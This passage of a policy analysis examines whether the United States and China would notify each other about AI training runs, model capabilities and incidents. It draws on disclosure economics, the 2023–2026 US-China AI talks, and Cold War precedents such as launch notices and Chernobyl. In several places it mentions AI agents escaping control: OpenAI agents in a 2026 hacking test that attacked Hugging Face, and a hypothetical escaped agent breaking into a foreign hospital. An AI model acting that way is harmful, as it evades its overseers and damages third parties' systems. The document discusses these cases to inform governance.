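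A notice doesn't limit what a state can do, so the trade-off matters less for notices than for treaties. But Coe and Vaynman point out that even a voluntary report can let a rival infer things the sender meant to keep secret, just as Heron's compute and start date revealed its finish date. Their model also leaves out accidents. The only danger in the model comes from the rival, so a state has no reason to share information out of fear of losing control of its own technology.

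### What silence tells a rival

A government may not be able to avoid all this by saying nothing, because silence can be as revealing as a report. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), following an argument by Sanford Grossman, shows this with a salesman who knows how good his product is and may withhold facts but can't lie. The buyer assumes that he would mention anything good and concludes that whatever he leaves out is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

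Economists call this unraveling. Suppose that an independent laboratory scores each country's AI precautions from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and that each government wants its rival to think well of its precautions. If everyone stayed silent, the rival would assume the average, 5.5, so governments with a score of 6 or more would gain by publishing it. Silence would then imply a score of at most 5, and the rival would assume 3, so governments with a 4 or 5 would publish too. Those with a 3, and then those with a 2, would publish for the same reason, and only a government with a 1 would have nothing to gain.

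Milgrom assumes that the buyer can check both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Between Washington and Beijing, that statement is harder to check than the individual facts, because China could prove that it had made three training runs without proving that it had not made a fourth. If nobody could check the scores either, every government would claim a 10, its rival would ignore the claim, and staying silent would put no government at a disadvantage.

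Silence is also less damaging if the rival doesn't know whether the government has anything to report. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of having received its score. Governments with scores of 1 to 4 can then stay silent, because the rival can't tell them apart from governments without a score. It assumes that silent governments have an average score of about 4.6. A government could exploit this by not asking its own companies for results.

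Unraveling also requires countries to agree on what counts as good news. They probably would for precautions, but not for capability. A country with a weak model may hide it to avoid pressure, and a country with a strong one may hide it to avoid theft, sabotage or a faster race. If capability runs from 1 to 10, and countries at 1 to 3 and 8 to 10 stay silent, their average is 5.5, the same as the rival would have assumed before any country disclosed. The rival learns only that a silent country's capability is either low or high, and a nervous government will focus on the possibility that it is high.

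Sometimes a government would like both sides to stay silent but can't rely on it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. The AI discloses strength because that keeps the attacker away, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence. The AI could prevent this only by committing in advance to reveal nothing. The United States may be in a similar position, since its companies keep publishing results that show how strong they are, and Beijing would wonder why if they suddenly stopped.

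### Facts that would decide between the models

Disclosure is more dangerous if the American lead is short compared with the time precautions take. Companies could help measure that time by recording how many weeks each safety test or repair delayed a release. With a rival close behind, the United States could probably take these precautions without losing its lead if the delays totaled two months, but probably not if they totaled two years.

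The record of past models could show how much luck matters. If the developer with the most compute nearly always had the best model six months later, luck matters little, and publicity is more likely to do harm. The case for publicity is stronger if the ranking often changed. Released models are the only evidence available, though they are an imperfect guide to a single race for superintelligence.

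Enmity could be measured by asking officials what chance of disaster they would accept in order to win. If a minister thought a rival's safe success was as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of his own side's success and a 30% chance of disaster, his enmity would be 0.3. Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead suggests a figure close to 1, but officials may answer differently when they also have to consider a disaster.

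The most direct evidence would be how developers have reacted to news of a rival's progress, such as OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability weeks before the rollout. The 2013 model's finding would deserve more weight if Chinese companies then shortened their safety tests or brought forward their training runs, and less if they carried on as before or spent longer on tests. A single announcement in such a busy summer would prove little, but the companies' schedules before and after several such announcements could show a pattern.

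## What the 2024 talks and the agreements on human control of weapons show

In the race models, what each side knows about the other is fixed from the start, but real governments choose what to tell each other. The United States and China have been making that choice about AI since late 2023. After most meetings, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the differences between the two are a fair guide to what each wanted.

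### Woodside and the United Nations

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also includes the agreement to hold talks, but leaves out the risks. It lists AI next to climate change among fields for cooperation, and includes Xi's complaint that American export controls and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests.

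Neither readout mentions an emergency line, but the Los Angeles Times traces the idea to this meeting, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting "a red phone for AI". If that is right, the two governments took almost three years to agree on the incident channel of September 2026.

The United States and China found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The American text stressed safety, while the Chinese text stressed access to the technology, much as the two governments' readouts from Woodside had. Supporting the resolutions committed both governments to little. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states,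 and these two left out military uses and did not require governments to tell rivals about particular models.

### One day in Geneva

The talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that before the talks, American officials planned to exchange first thoughts on technical risks, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and expected no joint statement. They ruled out cooperation on frontier research and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include export controls. When reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, an official declined to prejudge the discussion, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

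Beijing described the agenda differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the topics as the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls, which Washington had just excluded.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, with officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Commerce Department runs American export controls, the rules the Chinese delegates most wanted to change. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. He brought officials from the ministries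 of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's published list includes a defence ministry or an AI company, so the people who knew most about military systems and training schedules were probably absent.

After the talks, each government described the discussion as constructive but also made a complaint. The White House reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and objects to American restrictions. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, words the objection as one to "restrictions and repression". Geopolitechs summed up the result as very limited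 consensus and no agreement.

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account two years later. They said the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. The Chinese side, they said, treated American worries about runaway AI (systems that escape human control) as almost theoretical and soon turned the discussion to export controls.

The Chinese readout confirms the dispute over export controls but does not suggest that anyone dismissed the risks. It states that both sides presented their views on AI's dangers and recognised that the technology brings risks as well as opportunities. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cites experts who blame American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. No Chinese participant seems to have described the meeting publicly in as much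 detail as the newspaper's sources.

The newspaper did not name the four, and they tell the story from the American side. Their hopes were also higher than the modest aims officials had announced, although officials often hope for more than they announce. The American statement does not mention runaway AI, and the only specific concern in it is misuse. A Chinese delegate might well remember Geneva as the day the Americans accused China of misusing AI and refused to discuss chips.

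Even if the four are right about what happened, the Chinese delegates may not have meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they did, and told the newspaper that Chinese officials found loss of control "a bit abstract" because their own companies were putting AI to practical uses. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts that China was as indifferent to AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed.

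Sullivan's reading implies that Chinese officials would take safety talks more seriously once the danger looked real to them, whereas if their indifference was a bargaining position, they would have kept holding out for chips. In September 2026, months after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both governments, Beijing accepted the incident channel in talks that excluded chip controls. A Fudan University article also finds that both sides have begun to recognise the need to govern the risks of frontier models. This evidence fits Sullivan's reading better, though the channel has so few published terms that Beijing may have had little reason to refuse it.

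The Geneva talks are weak evidence about notification in particular. None of the accounts mentions a proposal to exchange notices about training runs or unreleased models, so China did not refuse one there. The American side had excluded frontier research from the talks before they began.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Their one new result on AI was a sentence about nuclear weapons. It appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs included it in its main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and in a fuller summary a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

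| | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Fuller Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" for it | The presidents "stressed the need" for it | The presidents "affirmed the need" for it |
| Risks of AI systems | Need to address them | No mention | Need to deal with them |
| Military AI | Develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention | Take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

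The American readout and the fuller Chinese summary match so closely that officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand. Beijing dropped the passages on AI risks and military AI from its main readout but kept the sentence on nuclear weapons, so it was evidently content for the public to notice it.

The sentence commits each side to very little. It does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and it covers only "the decision to use" a nuclear weapon. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the accord, would be a much bigger promise, because command and control also includes the sensors, communications and planning that lead up to a decision. An AI system could tell a president that 200 missiles are on their way, recommend a response and leave six minutes to choose. The president would still keep to the Lima statement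 by making the decision, even if all the information came from a machine that was wrong.

The United States gave up nothing in Lima because it had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in the actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

Discussing the agreement in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing its nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and build from basic principles.

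Each government also gave up little by making the statement, because it has its own reasons to keep to it. A launch ordered by a faulty machine would bring retaliation on the country that made the mistake, and a leader who lets a machine decide gives up the greatest power of the office. Each would probably keep a human in charge whatever the other did. By contrast, a government that notifies its rival of its AI work loses something and gains only if the rival replies, so an exchange of notices lasts only while both sides expect it to continue.

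China may have had slightly more to give up. A country with a small arsenal has to worry that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond, and automatic retaliation is one answer. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though humans reportedly kept a role in it. A reporter reminded Sullivan that weeks before Lima, China had refused to sign a Seoul declaration against AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only that the two sides had no such agreement at Woodside and now had one. China may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred one sentence agreed with Washington to a long document written by others.

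Unlike a training run, a promise about who will make a decision has no start date, size or place to announce, so neither side had to send a notice.

Checking the promise would have been nearly impossible. An inspector would have to read the software of a nuclear command system and watch how officers used it, and would learn how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse this kind of openness. Even if a state let the inspector in, it could change the software a week later. The two governments could do without checks only because neither saw much reason for the other to cheat, and they do not have that confidence about unreleased AI models.

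### A dialogue with one round

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he was not predicting further steps and had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, had warned after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks (RSIS 2024).

The 2024 dialogue seems to have had no second round, although Biden's officials had eight months left in office after Geneva. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to take it up, but that they were more laissez-faire about AI and did not seem particularly interested. Interest returned only with Mythos, and the two governments agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026.

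The Lima statement lasted better over these 18 months than the dialogue did, because each government can keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons without holding meetings. A notification system would be much easier to neglect. It needs offices that stay open under a new president, and the Geneva dialogue did not continue after its first change of president.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would be a much wider promise than the one in Lima, which covered only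 nuclear weapons.

The evidence for this agreement is thinner. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi himself said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The remark does not mention the military. Xinhua covers what the two sides agreed in a separate paragraph, which mentions drawing up an action plan for a stable relationship but not AI.

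Xi's phrase was not new either. It had already appeared in the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) in September, when Xi visited the White House. Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

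Human control probably did come up at the summit. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. Most likely, each leader said something in favour of human control and Bessent called it an agreement. Some of the press then strengthened the claim. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) attributes the promise in its headline to both leaders, although the article relies on Bessent's interview and a more general line from Xinhua.

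If the understanding does exist, its meaning depends on which of Bessent's statements one takes literally. "Any military decisions" would rule out the automatic guns that warships of both navies carry to shoot down incoming missiles, since a sailor often has no time to approve each shot. Later in the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A general could satisfy that by approving an operation in the morning and letting software choose the targets for the rest of the day.

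The difference matters because armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A strict version of the Shenzhen understanding would therefore require both armed forces to give up some speed, whereas the version on record requires them to give up almost nothing. Like the Lima statement, it requires no notices or checks. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

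### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Sullivan called the Lima accord "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two countries could do something on AI. Officials who have agreed on one sentence may find the next agreement easier. The incident channel is some evidence for this, since it requires more than Lima did. A government can honour the Lima statement without doing anything new, but to use the channel it has to admit that one of its country's AI systems has caused trouble.

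The first agreement, though, probably did not lead to the second. A different administration decided to talk again, a year and a half after Lima, and trade negotiators worked out the channel, not the officials who had gone to Geneva. Sullivan himself said that Washington's attitude had changed in "the past few weeks", after Mythos appeared. A model that alarmed both governments would probably have brought them to talks even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons. The earlier talks may still have saved some time, because the idea of an emergency channel remained under consideration after they ended. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were exploring how to revive talks on one.

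A sceptic would say that the two governments make only agreements that require them to reveal nothing. Woodside, the two resolutions, the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding all fit this description. The incident channel is an exception on paper, because any alert reveals something, but neither government has announced sending one. So far the channel is only a promise to share information, and the sceptic can reasonably expect both sides to break it when an alert would be embarrassing.

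The sceptic may be wrong about the reason, however. The agreements that revealed nothing were also vague, voluntary and undemanding, any of which could explain why the governments accepted them. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear early warning would help show which explanation is right. It would reveal no more than the Lima statement did, but the armed forces would have to give up something they might find useful. If Washington and Beijing refused that too, their reluctance would have more to do with what they had to give up than with secrecy. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is the reverse case, because the governments would reveal a little information but give up little else.

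The two governments do share information in other fields. In Lima they affirmed the importance of exchanging information on new drug trends, and in Shenzhen Xi praised their joint work against drugs and telephone fraud. Neither government can judge the other's strength from a tip about a drug gang.

An alert that criminals are using a model to attack banks would be quite similar to such a tip, and the incident channel could plausibly carry it. But if an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital, sending an alert would require the United States to admit a failure of American technology. Neither government is known to have made that kind of admission about AI to the other since 2023.

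## What earlier notification agreements between rivals show

Rival governments have told each other about tank exercises, missile launches and reactor accidents since the 1970s, and some of these notices have continued through wars. Other governments sent false declarations for years, or said nothing about an event until a neighbour's instruments detected it.

### Military exercises in Europe

An army practising an invasion looks much like one preparing to invade. During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both held large exercises in Europe, so each had reason to reassure the other. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The scheme was voluntary, and governments could send notices with very little detail. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced its huge Zapad-81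 exercise nearby without giving the number of troops.

The same states, meeting as the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), adopted stricter rules five years later. CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) requires written notice at least 42 days before an exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. For amphibious landings and parachute drops, the threshold is 3,000 troops. The notice must give the exercise's purpose, dates and area, the number of troops from each country, the tanks, artillery and helicopters involved, and a short description of each phase.

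The other side could check much of this itself. The host had to invite foreign observers to any exercise with more than 17,000 troops, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, and states could demand inspections at short notice. Negotiators had little hope of a useful agreement until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its own soil. American officers carried out the first one a year later, near Minsk.

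In the last days of the talks, the two alliances argued mainly about the threshold. NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, but its military advisers didn't think the difference would matter much in practice. Negotiators choosing a threshold in FLOP for training runs might also find that agreeing on a number matters more than getting it exactly right.

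The Stockholm rules make an exception for exercises that begin without warning to the troops themselves, which a government has to announce only when they start. Later agreements kept the exception, and in February 2014 Russia ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia about the forces gathering on its border. Russia did not explain them, and invaded within two weeks. Notices can prevent a war that neither side wants, but they can do little to stop a government that has decided to attack.

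### American and Soviet missile launches

A government that detects a missile launched from its rival's territory may have less than half an hour to decide whether it is under attack. The United States and Soviet Union's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) therefore covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including tests. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching country must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will fall. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another one.

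The agreement requires little else. For a launch from a submarine, the sender can name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to declare. It does not have to give the type of missile, the purpose of the test or the result. The recipient therefore learns that the launch is not an attack, but learns almost nothing about how good the missile is.

Washington and Moscow finished the agreement in about two weeks. They had already drafted similar wording for START, the much larger treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States proposed in mid-May that they agree on the part about launches separately. They signed on 31 May, three years before START was ready.

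Alberque, Pomper and colleagues found no reported disruptions to the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices in their history of such notices, *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Pacific Forum, 2026). Russia says it kept sending notices even after it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Most of the records are confidential, but American satellites can detect missile launches, so the United States would know if Russia failed to send a notice.

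More ambitious plans did worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share warning data around the clock, but it never opened. Alberque and colleagues blame disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes, and conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones. Voluntary notification did not last either. Russia announced missile tests and satellite launches for years, but stopped around 2008 because the United States and others were not doing the same, according to The Moscow Times.

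A launch notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

### What China has agreed to

In October 2009, China and Russia agreed to notify each other of all space launches, and of ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in each other's direction. China has not made the same promise to the United States. Either country could withhold a missile notice "in exceptional cases" for the first five years, and up to two a year for the next five. The notices are confidential. When the agreement was about to expire in 2020, the two defence ministers extended it by ten years, according to China's State Council (2020).

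Beijing has avoided negotiating a similar agreement with Washington. Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons. China may fear that American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch, or that notices would draw attention to the number of Chinese tests. It also worries that the United States would take more risks in East Asia if it felt safer there. China does not normally fire test missiles eastwards, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so the two countries have needed notices less than Washington and Moscow did.

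The United States and China have a voluntary notification agreement, the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014). One of its two annexes covers briefings about white papers, strategies and other official publications, which officials may give before or at the same time as the public release. The other covers invitations to watch exercises. Neither annex obliges a government to announce an exercise or a missile launch. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the memorandum requires very little of its signatories.

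The memorandum could still be a useful template for AI, because it includes some things the incident channel lacks. It names the offices responsible, provides for an annual review of the notices sent, and bars each side from showing a notice to others without written consent. The governments can add annexes whenever both agree, and they intended to expand the memorandum gradually in this way. Some supporters of AI notices have a similar staged exchange in mind.

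In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in 44 years, and told the United States beforehand. A Pentagon spokeswoman called the notice "a step in the right direction," according to Bloomberg Law's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024). Reports agree that China also told Australia, France and New Zealand. Some reports also list Japan, but the Japanese government disputed this, according to Semafor's *China test-fires first intercontinental ballistic missile in decades* (2024).

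When China tested an ICBM over the Pacific, the United States sent an aircraft to collect optical and electronic data on the missile and its warhead, according to an analyst quoted in Arms Control Today's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. Beijing is thought to fear that giving notice of a test helps other states collect this kind of data. But China also publishes warnings to ships and aircraft before missile tests, so the United States might have sent the aircraft even without the notice.

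China again gave notice before it fired a missile from a submarine into the South Pacific on 6 July 2026. New Zealand said it had two hours' warning (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*). An American official told The Washington Times (2026) that Beijing had notified Washington a few hours ahead but gave no details of the test. Washington complained that this fell short of what other established nuclear powers do (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). China said it had notified the relevant countries and followed international practice (quoted in ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*).

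Both accounts can be true. No agreement between the two countries requires at least 24 hours' notice or lists what a notice must contain, so a few words sent two hours ahead count as advance notice. The 2024 and 2026 tests show that Beijing will sometimes warn Washington when it doesn't have to, though the warning may contain very little.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. The rules for the defence hotline require either side to request a call 48 hours ahead, except in an emergency.

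The lines have worked worst in emergencies. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. According to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*, Beijing halted calls between regional commanders, along with defence policy and maritime safety talks, in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The following February, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

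One reason is that Chinese officers may not be free to answer calls. Alberque and colleagues note that the Communist Party insists on political control of direct contact with the Americans. They also cite a Pentagon report arguing that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. On this view, Beijing refuses calls as a protest, and a crisis is the natural time to do so. Still, senior officers used the defence line successfully in 2018, and in 2019 China started a call on it for the first time.

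The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea is sturdier. It bans specific dangerous manoeuvres, gives ships a set of signals and requires an annual meeting. The two navies negotiated it and carry it out themselves, which partly shields it from politics. China refused to copy it, arguing that such an agreement implied hostility. In 1998 China accepted a maritime agreement that requires little more than meetings.

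Those meetings are now fairly regular. The Shanghai talks of November 2026 followed a round in Hawaii in May and settled the topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The crisis communication talks in Washington that month were the fourth of their kind.

A memorandum on crisis communication and accident prevention remains unfinished. Beijing announced on 26 September that the Chinese and US militaries would sign it as soon as possible, but the White House left it off its list of summit results. The Chinese announcement did not specify whether the memorandum would create a new hotline or which events would trigger a call, udn reported. Beijing seems keener on this memorandum than Washington. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of Hong Kong reporting, China proposed it, and the Pentagon, White House and State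 Department disagreed about how much it should cover.

### Three cases of under-notification

The best-known failure to notify followed a nuclear accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government published a few sentences about the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

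Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may spread significant radiation across a border, and give its time, place and nature. It must then supply information that other countries need to protect themselves, such as the accident's likely cause, the amount of radiation released and the weather. Each state must also name a contact point available at all hours. The United States and China have not publicly named one for AI.

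The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. These are among the other nuclear accidents that states "may" report under article 3. All five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents anyway, but a declaration is easier to ignore than a duty. An AI agreement could easily have the same split, requiring notices about companies' models but leaving notices about military systems to each government's discretion.

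Even the duty to notify has a weakness, because the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant had released any ruthenium.

The Soviet Union deliberately deceived other states about its biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union sent declarations from 1987 onwards but disclosed no weapons work, although it was running a very large programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

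Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992, and in a declaration that year Russia acknowledged offensive work going back to 1946. A deal on further visits broke down over access to military laboratories, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspectors who see too much. The US government still believes that Russia has a biological weapons programme.

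A government can't report an accident in a secret programme without revealing the programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, because the truth would have revealed what the plant was making. A government running a secret AI project would have the same reason to keep quiet about an escaped model.

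Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must regularly report subsidies that favour particular companies or industries, including their amount, purpose and duration. China joined in 2001, but by mid-2011 it had filed only one report, which covered the years up to 2004.

Under WTO rules, a member that believes another has left out a subsidy first raises it with that member. If the other still does not report the subsidy promptly, the first member may report it to the subsidies committee, which is called counter-notification. In October 2011, the United States counter-notified about 200 Chinese programmes, which American officials had found largely by reading published Chinese laws and government documents. Later that month, China filed its second report, covering 2005 to 2008. China did not report any provincial subsidies until 2016.

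Counter-notification led to more disclosure without anyone being punished. It worked partly because the evidence was public, so Washington could produce it without exposing intelligence sources. Reporting is also easier because a report does not count as an admission that a subsidy breaks the rules. But China's later reports were slow and incomplete, and Washington could list only the programmes it had found.

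### Visible events and hidden research

Earlier notification agreements mostly support the conclusion that rivals notify each other of events that the other side would see anyway and might mistake for an attack.

| Event | Could the rival see it anyway? | Could it look like an attack? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exercises in Europe | Yes | Yes | Sent regular notices from 1987 |
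| American and Soviet missile launches | Yes, within minutes | Yes | Have sent notices since 1988 |
| Chinese long-range missile tests over the Pacific | Yes | Yes | Gave some notice in 2024 and 2026, without an agreement |
| Chernobyl | Yes, within days | No | Kept silent until Sweden raised the alarm |
| Soviet biological weapons work | Hardly | No | Sent false declarations |
| Chinese subsidies | Partly, from published documents | No | Sent late and incomplete reports |

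When an activity is already visible to a rival, a notice tells the rival little that it would not have found out, and a missing notice is easy to spot. These cases can't show which effect matters more. China's refusal to regularise its launch notices shows that visibility and the risk of a misunderstanding are not enough to produce an agreement. The sender must also fear the consequences of a misunderstanding for itself. Washington and Moscow each had strong reason to fear them, because they had thousands of warheads ready to fire at each other.

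Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and these six are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. They also leave out agreements that governments considered but never proposed.

Governments have occasionally agreed to share information about research or performance, but under special conditions. START, signed in 1991, required each side to give the other access to the measurements its missiles transmitted or recorded in test flights, such as speed, acceleration and the performance of each stage. Of these agreements, START came closest to requiring a capability notice, but the measurements came from missiles that had already flown, and they helped each side check that the other was keeping to limits on its arsenal. New START kept a much smaller exchange, covering up to five flights a year.

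The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol goes further, requiring states that accept it in full to declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material, and their general plans for the next ten years. But they make these declarations to an international inspectorate, and most have already renounced nuclear weapons. The biological declarations covered laboratories and encouraged governments to publish research, but they too belonged to a treaty that banned the weapons. None of these agreements required a state to tell a competitor how close it was to a breakthrough it was still free to pursue.

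### Which AI notices these cases support

Incident notices have the most precedents. Besides the convention that followed Chernobyl, a 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI agent's break-in at a foreign hospital would be a similar event, but harder to trace. Sweden could use wind direction to trace Chernobyl's fallout to the Soviet Union, whereas an agent can send its traffic through hijacked computers in several countries.

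Advance notice of a training run resembles a Stockholm notice in having a threshold, a lead time of several weeks, a location, a size and a purpose. But troops go home after an exercise, while a training run leaves the sender with a stronger model. States used Stockholm notices to reassure rivals that a frightening activity was harmless, whereas a state giving notice of Heron would be warning its rival that an activity which looks harmless from outside might soon put that rival at a disadvantage. Such a notice could still calm a government that already feared something worse, but the Stockholm rules' record is weak evidence that rivals would agree to send one.

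A notice about an AI model's capabilities resembles the missile test-flight data that the superpowers gave each other under START. They shared that data only as part of a treaty limiting the missiles. The United States and China have no agreed limits on AI models that such notices could help verify.

The closest match to a missile-launch notice would be a warning before a large test of a model's hacking skills. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in such a test. If they had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could have taken it for an American operation. A notice modelled on the 1988 agreement might run:

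> Between 3 and 7 May a company in our territory will test a model's hacking skills on its own computers. If you see traffic from the addresses below, the test has gone wrong. Block the traffic and call this number.

Like a notice of a missile launch, a notice of an AI test would give a date, an origin and a window of a few days without revealing how capable the model is. It would be less reassuring, because an escaped agent could attack from addresses not listed in the notice, and a spy could use the announced test as cover. Companies also test models far more often than armies launch long-range missiles, so governments would have to limit the notices to the few tests in which a model is most likely to escape. But they could try this without agreeing on a definition of frontier AI or a FLOP threshold.

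## Whether each government knows enough to notify

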